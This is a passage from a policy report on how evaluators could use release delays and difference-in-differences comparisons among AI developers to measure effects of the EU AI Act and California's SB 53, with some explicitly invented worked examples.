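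The triple difference is useful here because OpenAI changed several things at once. On the day it introduced Dots, it also began rolling out a new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to Pro subscribers before Business ones. The triple difference removes the effect of that rollout as long as OpenAI did the same in Canada and Europe, but it can't remove the effect of a change that reached Pro subscribers in only one of them. On 28 October OpenAI began letting American Pro subscribers exchange text messages with their dots, so Canada is a better comparison than the United States.

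The design depends on whether European Business Premium subscribers had Dots in October, which the evaluator would have to confirm. OpenAI's September notes imply that they did, because the notes exclude only Pro. But Asianet Newsable describes the December expansion as bringing Dots to Europe "across subscription plans", which could mean that business customers had also waited. If so, no European group had the product in October, and the evaluator could not compare Europeans with and without it.

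Subscribers who changed plans are the main source of leakage. A consultant in Berlin who moved to Business Premium to get Dots probably wanted it more than most. If the evaluator counts her in the Business Premium group, the Pro group is left mostly with people who did not mind waiting, and the estimated loss is too small. Grouping people by the plan they had on 28 September avoids this.

Subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan could be the unexposed third group, since none of them had Dots anywhere until December. They can serve as a comparison only until 2 December, when they and European Pro subscribers both got Dots. The evaluator can still check whether European Pro subscribers then caught up with Canadian ones.

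Even a clean result would measure only the value of Dots. OpenAI gave no reason for the delay, and people in several countries outside the EU also waited, so nobody could attribute the lost hour to a particular law.

### The American withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The export control directive of June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models, passes the timing test better than any company's delay. A government imposed it for national security reasons unrelated to the performance of European office workers.

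The available comparison depends on how Anthropic withdrew access to its models. If only people without American citizenship lost access, an evaluator could compare American and French engineers in the same Paris office, who share a manager, public holidays and EU law. An American could still run a French colleague's question through Fable, which would make the measured loss too small. If everyone lost access, the evaluator could only compare people who had relied on Fable with people who had relied on another company's model. Because those people chose their models, the evaluator would need evidence that the two groups' work had followed parallel trends before the withdrawal.

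Either way, the episode can show the effects of suddenly losing a frontier model, but not the effects of European law. It can also distort other studies. If an evaluator used June and July 2026 as the baseline for the AI Act's enforcement powers, which began on 2 August, that baseline would cover a period when European customers had just lost a widely used model. Some of the change after August could come from those customers settling on a replacement.

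### What the cases can be used for

The table shows how useful each case is as evidence of what people lose when a product is missing. None of the cases measures the effect of the AI Act on safety.

| Case | Main strength | Main weakness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy (2023) | A regulator imposed the ban without warning | One country, four weeks, and many people looking for VPNs | Usable for short-run effects on work |
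| Claude 3 Opus web app (2024) | The length of the delay is known | The API stayed open | Weak; shows at most what consumers lost by using something else |
| Llama, multimodal version (2024) | Meta treated the EU and the UK differently | Anyone could pass on the files | Weak without data on who used it |
| Meta AI and Sora (2024) | Delays of about twelve weeks or more | Companies chose the timing, and rivals filled some of the gap | Weak for the value of AI in general; possible for particular uses |
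| Siri AI (2026) | The choice of devices followed the DMA | Many people own both devices | The best of the company-made gaps, with a third group |
| Dots (2026) | Some subscribers in Europe may have had it | OpenAI's wording leaves this uncertain | Promising if OpenAI confirms it |
| Muse (2026) | Launches on different dates in different countries | Meta launched with local retailers | Poor for shopping, and uncertain for anything else |
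| Trusted-access models (2026) | Developers know exactly who has access | They choose organisations for their work or their security | Poor, unless similar applicants missed out by chance |
| Fable and Mythos (2026) | A government chose the timing | It is unclear who kept access | Good if citizenship divided users; weak otherwise |

The outcome being studied also affects what an evaluator can learn. The last table applies only to release gaps that have passed the checks on timing and leakage.

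| Outcome | Can the gap inform it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time people take over everyday tasks | Can | It depends mostly on the tools a person has |
| Which rival products people switch to | Can | An evaluator can observe it directly in both places |
| Sales of European apps that would have used the product | Might | Many customers live outside the territory |
| Deepfakes that local users make | Might | The evaluator has to count them where people make them |
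| Serious incidents among local users | Might | Only if they are far more common than 12 a year, or the gap lasts much longer than 71 days |
| Whether the AI Act delayed the product | Cannot | This takes evidence about the company's reasons, such as internal documents |
| Whether a law made released models safer | Cannot | People without a model reveal nothing about its quality |
| How thoroughly developers test and secure models | Cannot | Developers do this work once for all countries |
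| Cyberattacks, pandemics and other cross-border harm | Cannot | Attackers can use the model from somewhere else |

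## Comparing developers by how much the regulation affects them

Release delays cannot show how thoroughly developers test their models, so an evaluator has to compare developers to measure that. The AI Act affects nearly all the large Western developers because they sell in Europe, though perhaps not to the same degree. If the Act changes how developers work, those more exposed to it should have changed more.

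### Controls with almost no exposure

Economists make this kind of comparison when a policy reaches a whole country at once. A national minimum wage covers every region, but it matters more where many workers earned less than the new minimum. De Chaisemartin, Ciccia and colleagues (2024), in *Difference-in-Differences Estimators When No Unit Remains Untreated*, work out what an evaluator can learn from such a policy. Their solution is to use units with exposure close to zero as the control group. If those units would have changed as much as everyone else without the policy, then

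effect per unit of exposure = (average change of all units − average change of near-zero units) / average exposure

The economists tried this on a 2002 American tax break that let firms deduct part of the price of new equipment immediately. Only 12 of 2,954 counties had no exposure to it, too few for a control group, so they added counties with very little exposure. They found that the tax break raised employment by about twice as much as the usual method had suggested.

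### Five developers and one slope

Suppose five developers sell in the EU, and an evaluator records how many days outside testers get with each new model. All the figures are invented.

| Developer | Share of revenue from the EU | Days before the Act | Days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 5% | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| Birch | 10% | 4 | 9 | +5 |
| Cedar | 20% | 6 | 15 | +9 |
| Damson | 25% | 5 | 18 | +13 |
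| Elm | 40% | 7 | 25 | +18 |

The straight line that fits these changes best is

change in days = 2 + 0.4 × EU share in percentage points

The slope, 0.4, means that a developer with 10 more points of EU revenue added 4 more days of testing. The line predicts a rise of 2 days for a developer with no EU revenue. The average developer added 10 days, and attributing the other 8 to the Act assumes that testing would have risen by 2 days without it.

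But no developer in the table has an EU share near zero. If a sixth one did, and its testing had risen by 2 days, the formula above would also give 0.4 days per point, and the evaluator wouldn't need to assume a straight line. Without the sixth developer, the evaluator can't tell how much testing would have changed without the Act. The table would look the same if, for example, the Act had added 3 days at every company that sells in Europe, whatever its share, and testing would otherwise have fallen by a day. De Chaisemartin and colleagues prove that without near-zero units, every possible effect, positive or negative, fits the data.

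The evaluator then needs another assumption. A 2025 version of their paper, *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences in Heterogeneous Adoption Designs without Stayers*, proposed bounds that depend on a limit to how strongly units can respond. Suppose the Act could not have changed any developer's testing by more than one day per point of EU share. Its effect on Alder was then between −5 and +5 days, so Alder's testing would have risen by 0 to 10 days without the Act. If the other developers would have followed the same trend, the Act's average effect was between 0 and 10 days. The April 2026 revision omits these bounds because they would often be too wide to be informative.

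The revision offers two other options. One shows only whether the Act increased or reduced testing, not by how much. It assumes that Alder's response to each point of exposure was at most four times the average developer's (four is the average share, 20, divided by Alder's 5). This rules out cases in which the Act reduced testing on average and reduced it even more at Alder, the company with the least business in Europe. Since Alder's testing rose by less than the average, the evaluator could conclude that the Act increased testing.

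The other option assumes that an EU share of 5 percent would have had the same effect on all five developers. The evaluator can then estimate the effect of each percentage point above 5 percent as (10 − 5) / (20 − 5), or 0.33 days. But this compares the Act with a world in which every developer had Alder's exposure, and a parliament is more likely to want to compare it with a world without the Act.

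All of these results also depend heavily on Elm. If Elm had added 3 days instead of 18, the slope would be zero. Elm might have added only 3 if its contract with a testing company had run out, or if it had already lengthened its tests the year before.

### What to count as exposure

The near-zero method assumes that a tiny exposure has a tiny effect. That is reasonable for a minimum wage, which hardly affects a region where almost nobody earns less than the minimum, but doubtful for the AI Act. A developer that earns 1 percent of its revenue in the EU has to carry out the same risk assessment as one that earns 40 percent there, unless it leaves the market. The developer with the smallest share may therefore have changed as much as the rest.

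The maximum fine makes revenue share look even less suitable, because a company with a smaller share of its revenue in the EU can risk losing a larger fraction of that revenue. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover, 5 percent of it from the EU, risks a fine of up to €600 million, or 60 percent of its EU revenue. A company with €100 million in turnover, 40 percent of it from the EU, risks up to €15 million, or 37.5 percent of its EU revenue.

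Measuring how far each developer fell short of the rules beforehand would be closer to the minimum-wage studies. A developer that already gave outside testers the 20 business days in the Code of Practice had no gap to close, while one that gave them 4 days had a gap of 16. This would give the evaluator some controls, but the parallel-trends assumption probably wouldn't hold, because a developer that tests very little has more room to improve with or without a law.

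### An event that reaches everyone

An evaluator may have only two groups of developers and no measure of exposure. Xu, Zhao and Ding (2024) study this case in *Factorial Difference-in-Differences*, where one event affects every unit and researchers compare units that differed beforehand. The two factors are the earlier difference and the event.

Their main example is China's Great Famine of 1958 to 1961. Other researchers had compared counties with strong and weak social capital, which they measured by the number of genealogy books that local families kept. Deaths rose sharply in both groups, but more where social capital was weak. Every county went through the famine, so none shows what would have happened without it.

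Suppose some developers had published a safety framework before the Act and others had not. Testing rises by 7 days in the first group and 12 days in the second, a difference of 5 days. Xu and colleagues show that this difference can have three meanings, depending on what the evaluator assumes.

If developers did not act in anticipation of the Act, and the two groups would have followed parallel trends without it, the 5-day estimate is the difference between the Act's effects on the two groups. The Act may have added 5 days in one group and none in the other, or 9 days in one and 4 in the other.

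To conclude that the Act added 5 days at the developers without a framework, the evaluator must also assume that it had no effect on the others. The same assumption is implausible for the famine, because it would mean that counties with strong social capital did not suffer. It is plausible for the Chinese rule of December 2014 that barred bonds rated below AAA from serving as collateral for loans. Bonds rated AA− were already ineligible, so the change should not have affected them and they make a good control group for AA bonds. Developers that met a duty in full before the Act could also serve as a control group, if an evaluator can find any.

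The third reading is that having a framework causes a developer to respond less. This requires a strong assumption that no test can confirm, which is that the groups don't differ in any other way that would affect how their testing changes. For example, early publishers may have been larger companies with more safety staff. *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (2017) makes the same point about training programmes: even if people with higher capacity gain more from a programme, raising someone's capacity wouldn't necessarily make it work better for them.

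### Four comparisons among real developers

The table lists the comparisons that an evaluator of frontier regulation could make today.

| Comparison | Who chose the groups | Rough number of units |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Code and non-signatories | Developers, by signing or refusing | One large Western non-signatory |
| Models released before and after 2 August 2025 | Developers, by setting release dates | About 18 models, from fewer developers |
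| Developers above and below $500 million in revenue (US state laws) | Legislators, after negotiation | Two to eight above the line, perhaps none below |
| Developers with much and little EU business | Developers, by deciding where to sell | A handful, with no reliable revenue figures |

#### Signatories and non-signatories

Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that developers who signed the Code could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A developer that already followed most of the Code could get these benefits with little extra work. So if signatories now test more than non-signatories, they might have done so even without the Code.

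In September 2026 the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 full signatories, plus xAI for the safety chapter. The number usable for a comparison is smaller, because the safety chapter applies to few of the signatories, which include companies such as Fastweb, an Italian telecoms operator. The membership may also have changed, since Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 initial signatories. An evaluator would have to find out whether the missing companies withdrew.

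The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Meta and three Chinese companies, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, as companies that did not sign. The Chinese companies were probably on a different trend, so Meta is the only usable comparison. If an evaluator compares ten developers and only Meta did not sign, Meta would show the smallest change by chance one time in ten, so even the strongest possible result would miss the usual 5 percent standard. A significant result would still show only the effect the Code adds to that of the Act.

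#### Models released before and after the cut-off date

Models already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so an evaluator can compare them with newer ones. This comparison has more units than the others because one developer makes many models. CSIS cites estimates that about 18 models exceeded the EU's compute threshold in May 2026.

Those 18 are not independent, since the same staff test successive models from one company. Developers also choose their release dates, and one that wanted to avoid the new duties could have launched in July. Even if none did, later models are more capable and need more testing with or without a law. An evaluator could include only models released within a few weeks of the date, but would then have very few.

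The cut-off is more useful for duties that a developer carries out separately for each model, such as documentation. If a company publishes a training summary for its 2026 model but not for its 2024 one, the Act is a likely reason. The evaluator can check again in August 2027, when the older models lose their exemption. If the company then publishes summaries for them, the evidence that the Act was the reason is stronger. The company might instead withdraw the old models from Europe.

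#### Revenue thresholds in state laws

Under California's SB 53, every company whose models pass the law's compute threshold must report serious incidents, but only the large ones must also adopt a safety framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The National Law Review says a company is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An evaluator would ideally compare companies just above and just below that line. The smaller ones would still be partly treated, so the comparison could only show the effect of the extra duties.

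Few companies would turn away customers to avoid writing a safety framework, so they seem unlikely to manipulate their revenue to stay below a threshold. But according to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to answer the bill's opponents. Companies between the two figures may be exempt because they, or others on their behalf, objected, which would make them a poor control group for the companies above the threshold.

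The bigger difficulty is finding developers below the revenue threshold. Training such a large model is expensive, and a parent company's revenue counts toward the threshold, so this group may contain only a few well-funded start-ups, or nobody. The number of developers above the threshold is also uncertain. CSIS's count implies two, while Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* says five to eight, although it also says that no current model passes the compute threshold. The counts may differ because the law includes companies that have only begun training such a model. A commentary on the legal website JD Supra cites a projection of about 30 models above the compute threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which would help if they came from many different companies.

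The evaluator can also study a company that grows past $500 million. It takes on the extra duties the following January, so the evaluator can compare its published policies before and after that date. All this would measure the effect of a Californian law, though, not of the AI Act.

#### Developers with little EU business

Developers that sell almost nothing in the EU are the natural choice for a group with near-zero exposure to the AI Act. Some may have stayed away because of the Act, in which case their low exposure is one of its effects. Evaluators usually avoid this problem by using exposure from before the law was known. That hardly works here, because most companies that now make only AI models had very little revenue anywhere when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021.

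The rules can still affect a company with low revenue. Arab 48 reports that the Commission sent its August 2026 requests for information to Chinese companies too, although Chinese developers are the obvious candidates for an unaffected group.

De Chaisemartin and colleagues provide a test for whether a dataset has near-zero units. It divides the lowest exposure by the gap between the lowest and the second lowest, and rules out near-zero units if the result is above 19. For the five invented developers the result is 5 / (10 − 5) = 1, so the test does not rule out near-zero units, even though Alder, the least exposed developer, earns 5 percent of its revenue in Europe. The test is reliable only in large samples, so passing it with five developers is very weak evidence that any of them is close to zero.

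### Ten developers who watch one another

There are roughly ten frontier developers in the world, so statistical inference is weak whichever comparison an evaluator chooses. When de Chaisemartin and colleagues simulated their method with 100 units, only 89 percent of their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect. The share reached 95 percent with 2,500 units.

Suppose an evaluator splits the ten developers into five more exposed and five less exposed, and their testing times change for reasons unrelated to the Act with a standard deviation of 8 days. By a rough calculation, the Act would have to add about 16 more days at the more exposed developers than at the less exposed ones for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. In the earlier invented example of outside testing, the total was 20 days.

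Copying between developers makes this worse. If the less exposed developers copy half of what the Act makes the others do, the Act has to add 32 days in the more exposed group to produce a gap of 16 days. As in the comparison between the EU and the United States, the evaluator sees only the difference between the effects on the two groups. Developers have clear opportunities to copy each other. *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others had joined a group led by the AI Office that coordinates on guidance, technical developments and research. Staff also move between companies, and each company can read what the others publish.

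Copying also means that ten developers provide less evidence than ten independent cases would. The methods that Alvarez and Ferman extend to small numbers of treated units assume that chance events affect each unit independently. If an embarrassing incident at one company leads three others to lengthen their tests, an evaluator who treats the four companies as independent counts one event four times.

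### Records that would help

With so few developers, evidence about why each one changed is more useful than a better estimator. Suppose a contract from 2023, before the Act became law, shows that Elm had already agreed to 15 of its 18 extra days of testing. The evaluator should then credit the Act with at most 3 days at Elm, and if the other four developers have no such contracts, the slope falls to zero.

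Internal policies are the easiest records to compare if developers keep a dated copy of every version. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and describe the allocation in their safety frameworks. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. An evaluator could look up when each company first filled each role and with what budget, and could rule out the Code as the reason if a company had filled all four by 2023.

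Test logs should record who the testers were, which version of the model they had, when they started and finished, and what the developer did with the results. The last item matters most, because if a company doubles its testing time but no result ever delays a release or changes a model, the extra days may be mostly for show.

Incident reports would be more useful if developers applied one definition to every country and to earlier years, and included near misses, which are more common than serious incidents.

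Many of these records should survive. CSIS notes that the AI Act requires developers to keep compliance documents for ten years, while other laws generally require them to be kept for the lifetime of the model plus five years. But these rules don't cover records from before the duties began, which every comparison needs as its baseline, so an evaluator should ask for those first.

The AI Office is in the best position to collect them. If it put the questions from its August requests to every developer, the answers would be comparable. Mondaq explains that the Commission may ask model providers for information needed to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. However, a question about testing in 2023, when neither article applied, might fall outside that power, so the Office may have to rely on voluntary answers. It already gathers some of the material. Uuk reports that it presented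 a review of AI capabilities and incidents to the Act's advisory forum in November 2026.

Researchers without such access can use scores that outsiders compile from public documents. CSIS cites the 2025 AI Safety Index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The index found that only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. If the same graders apply the same criteria every year, an evaluator can follow each company over time. But a company can raise its score by publishing more about tests it was already running, and the Act and the state laws push companies to publish more.
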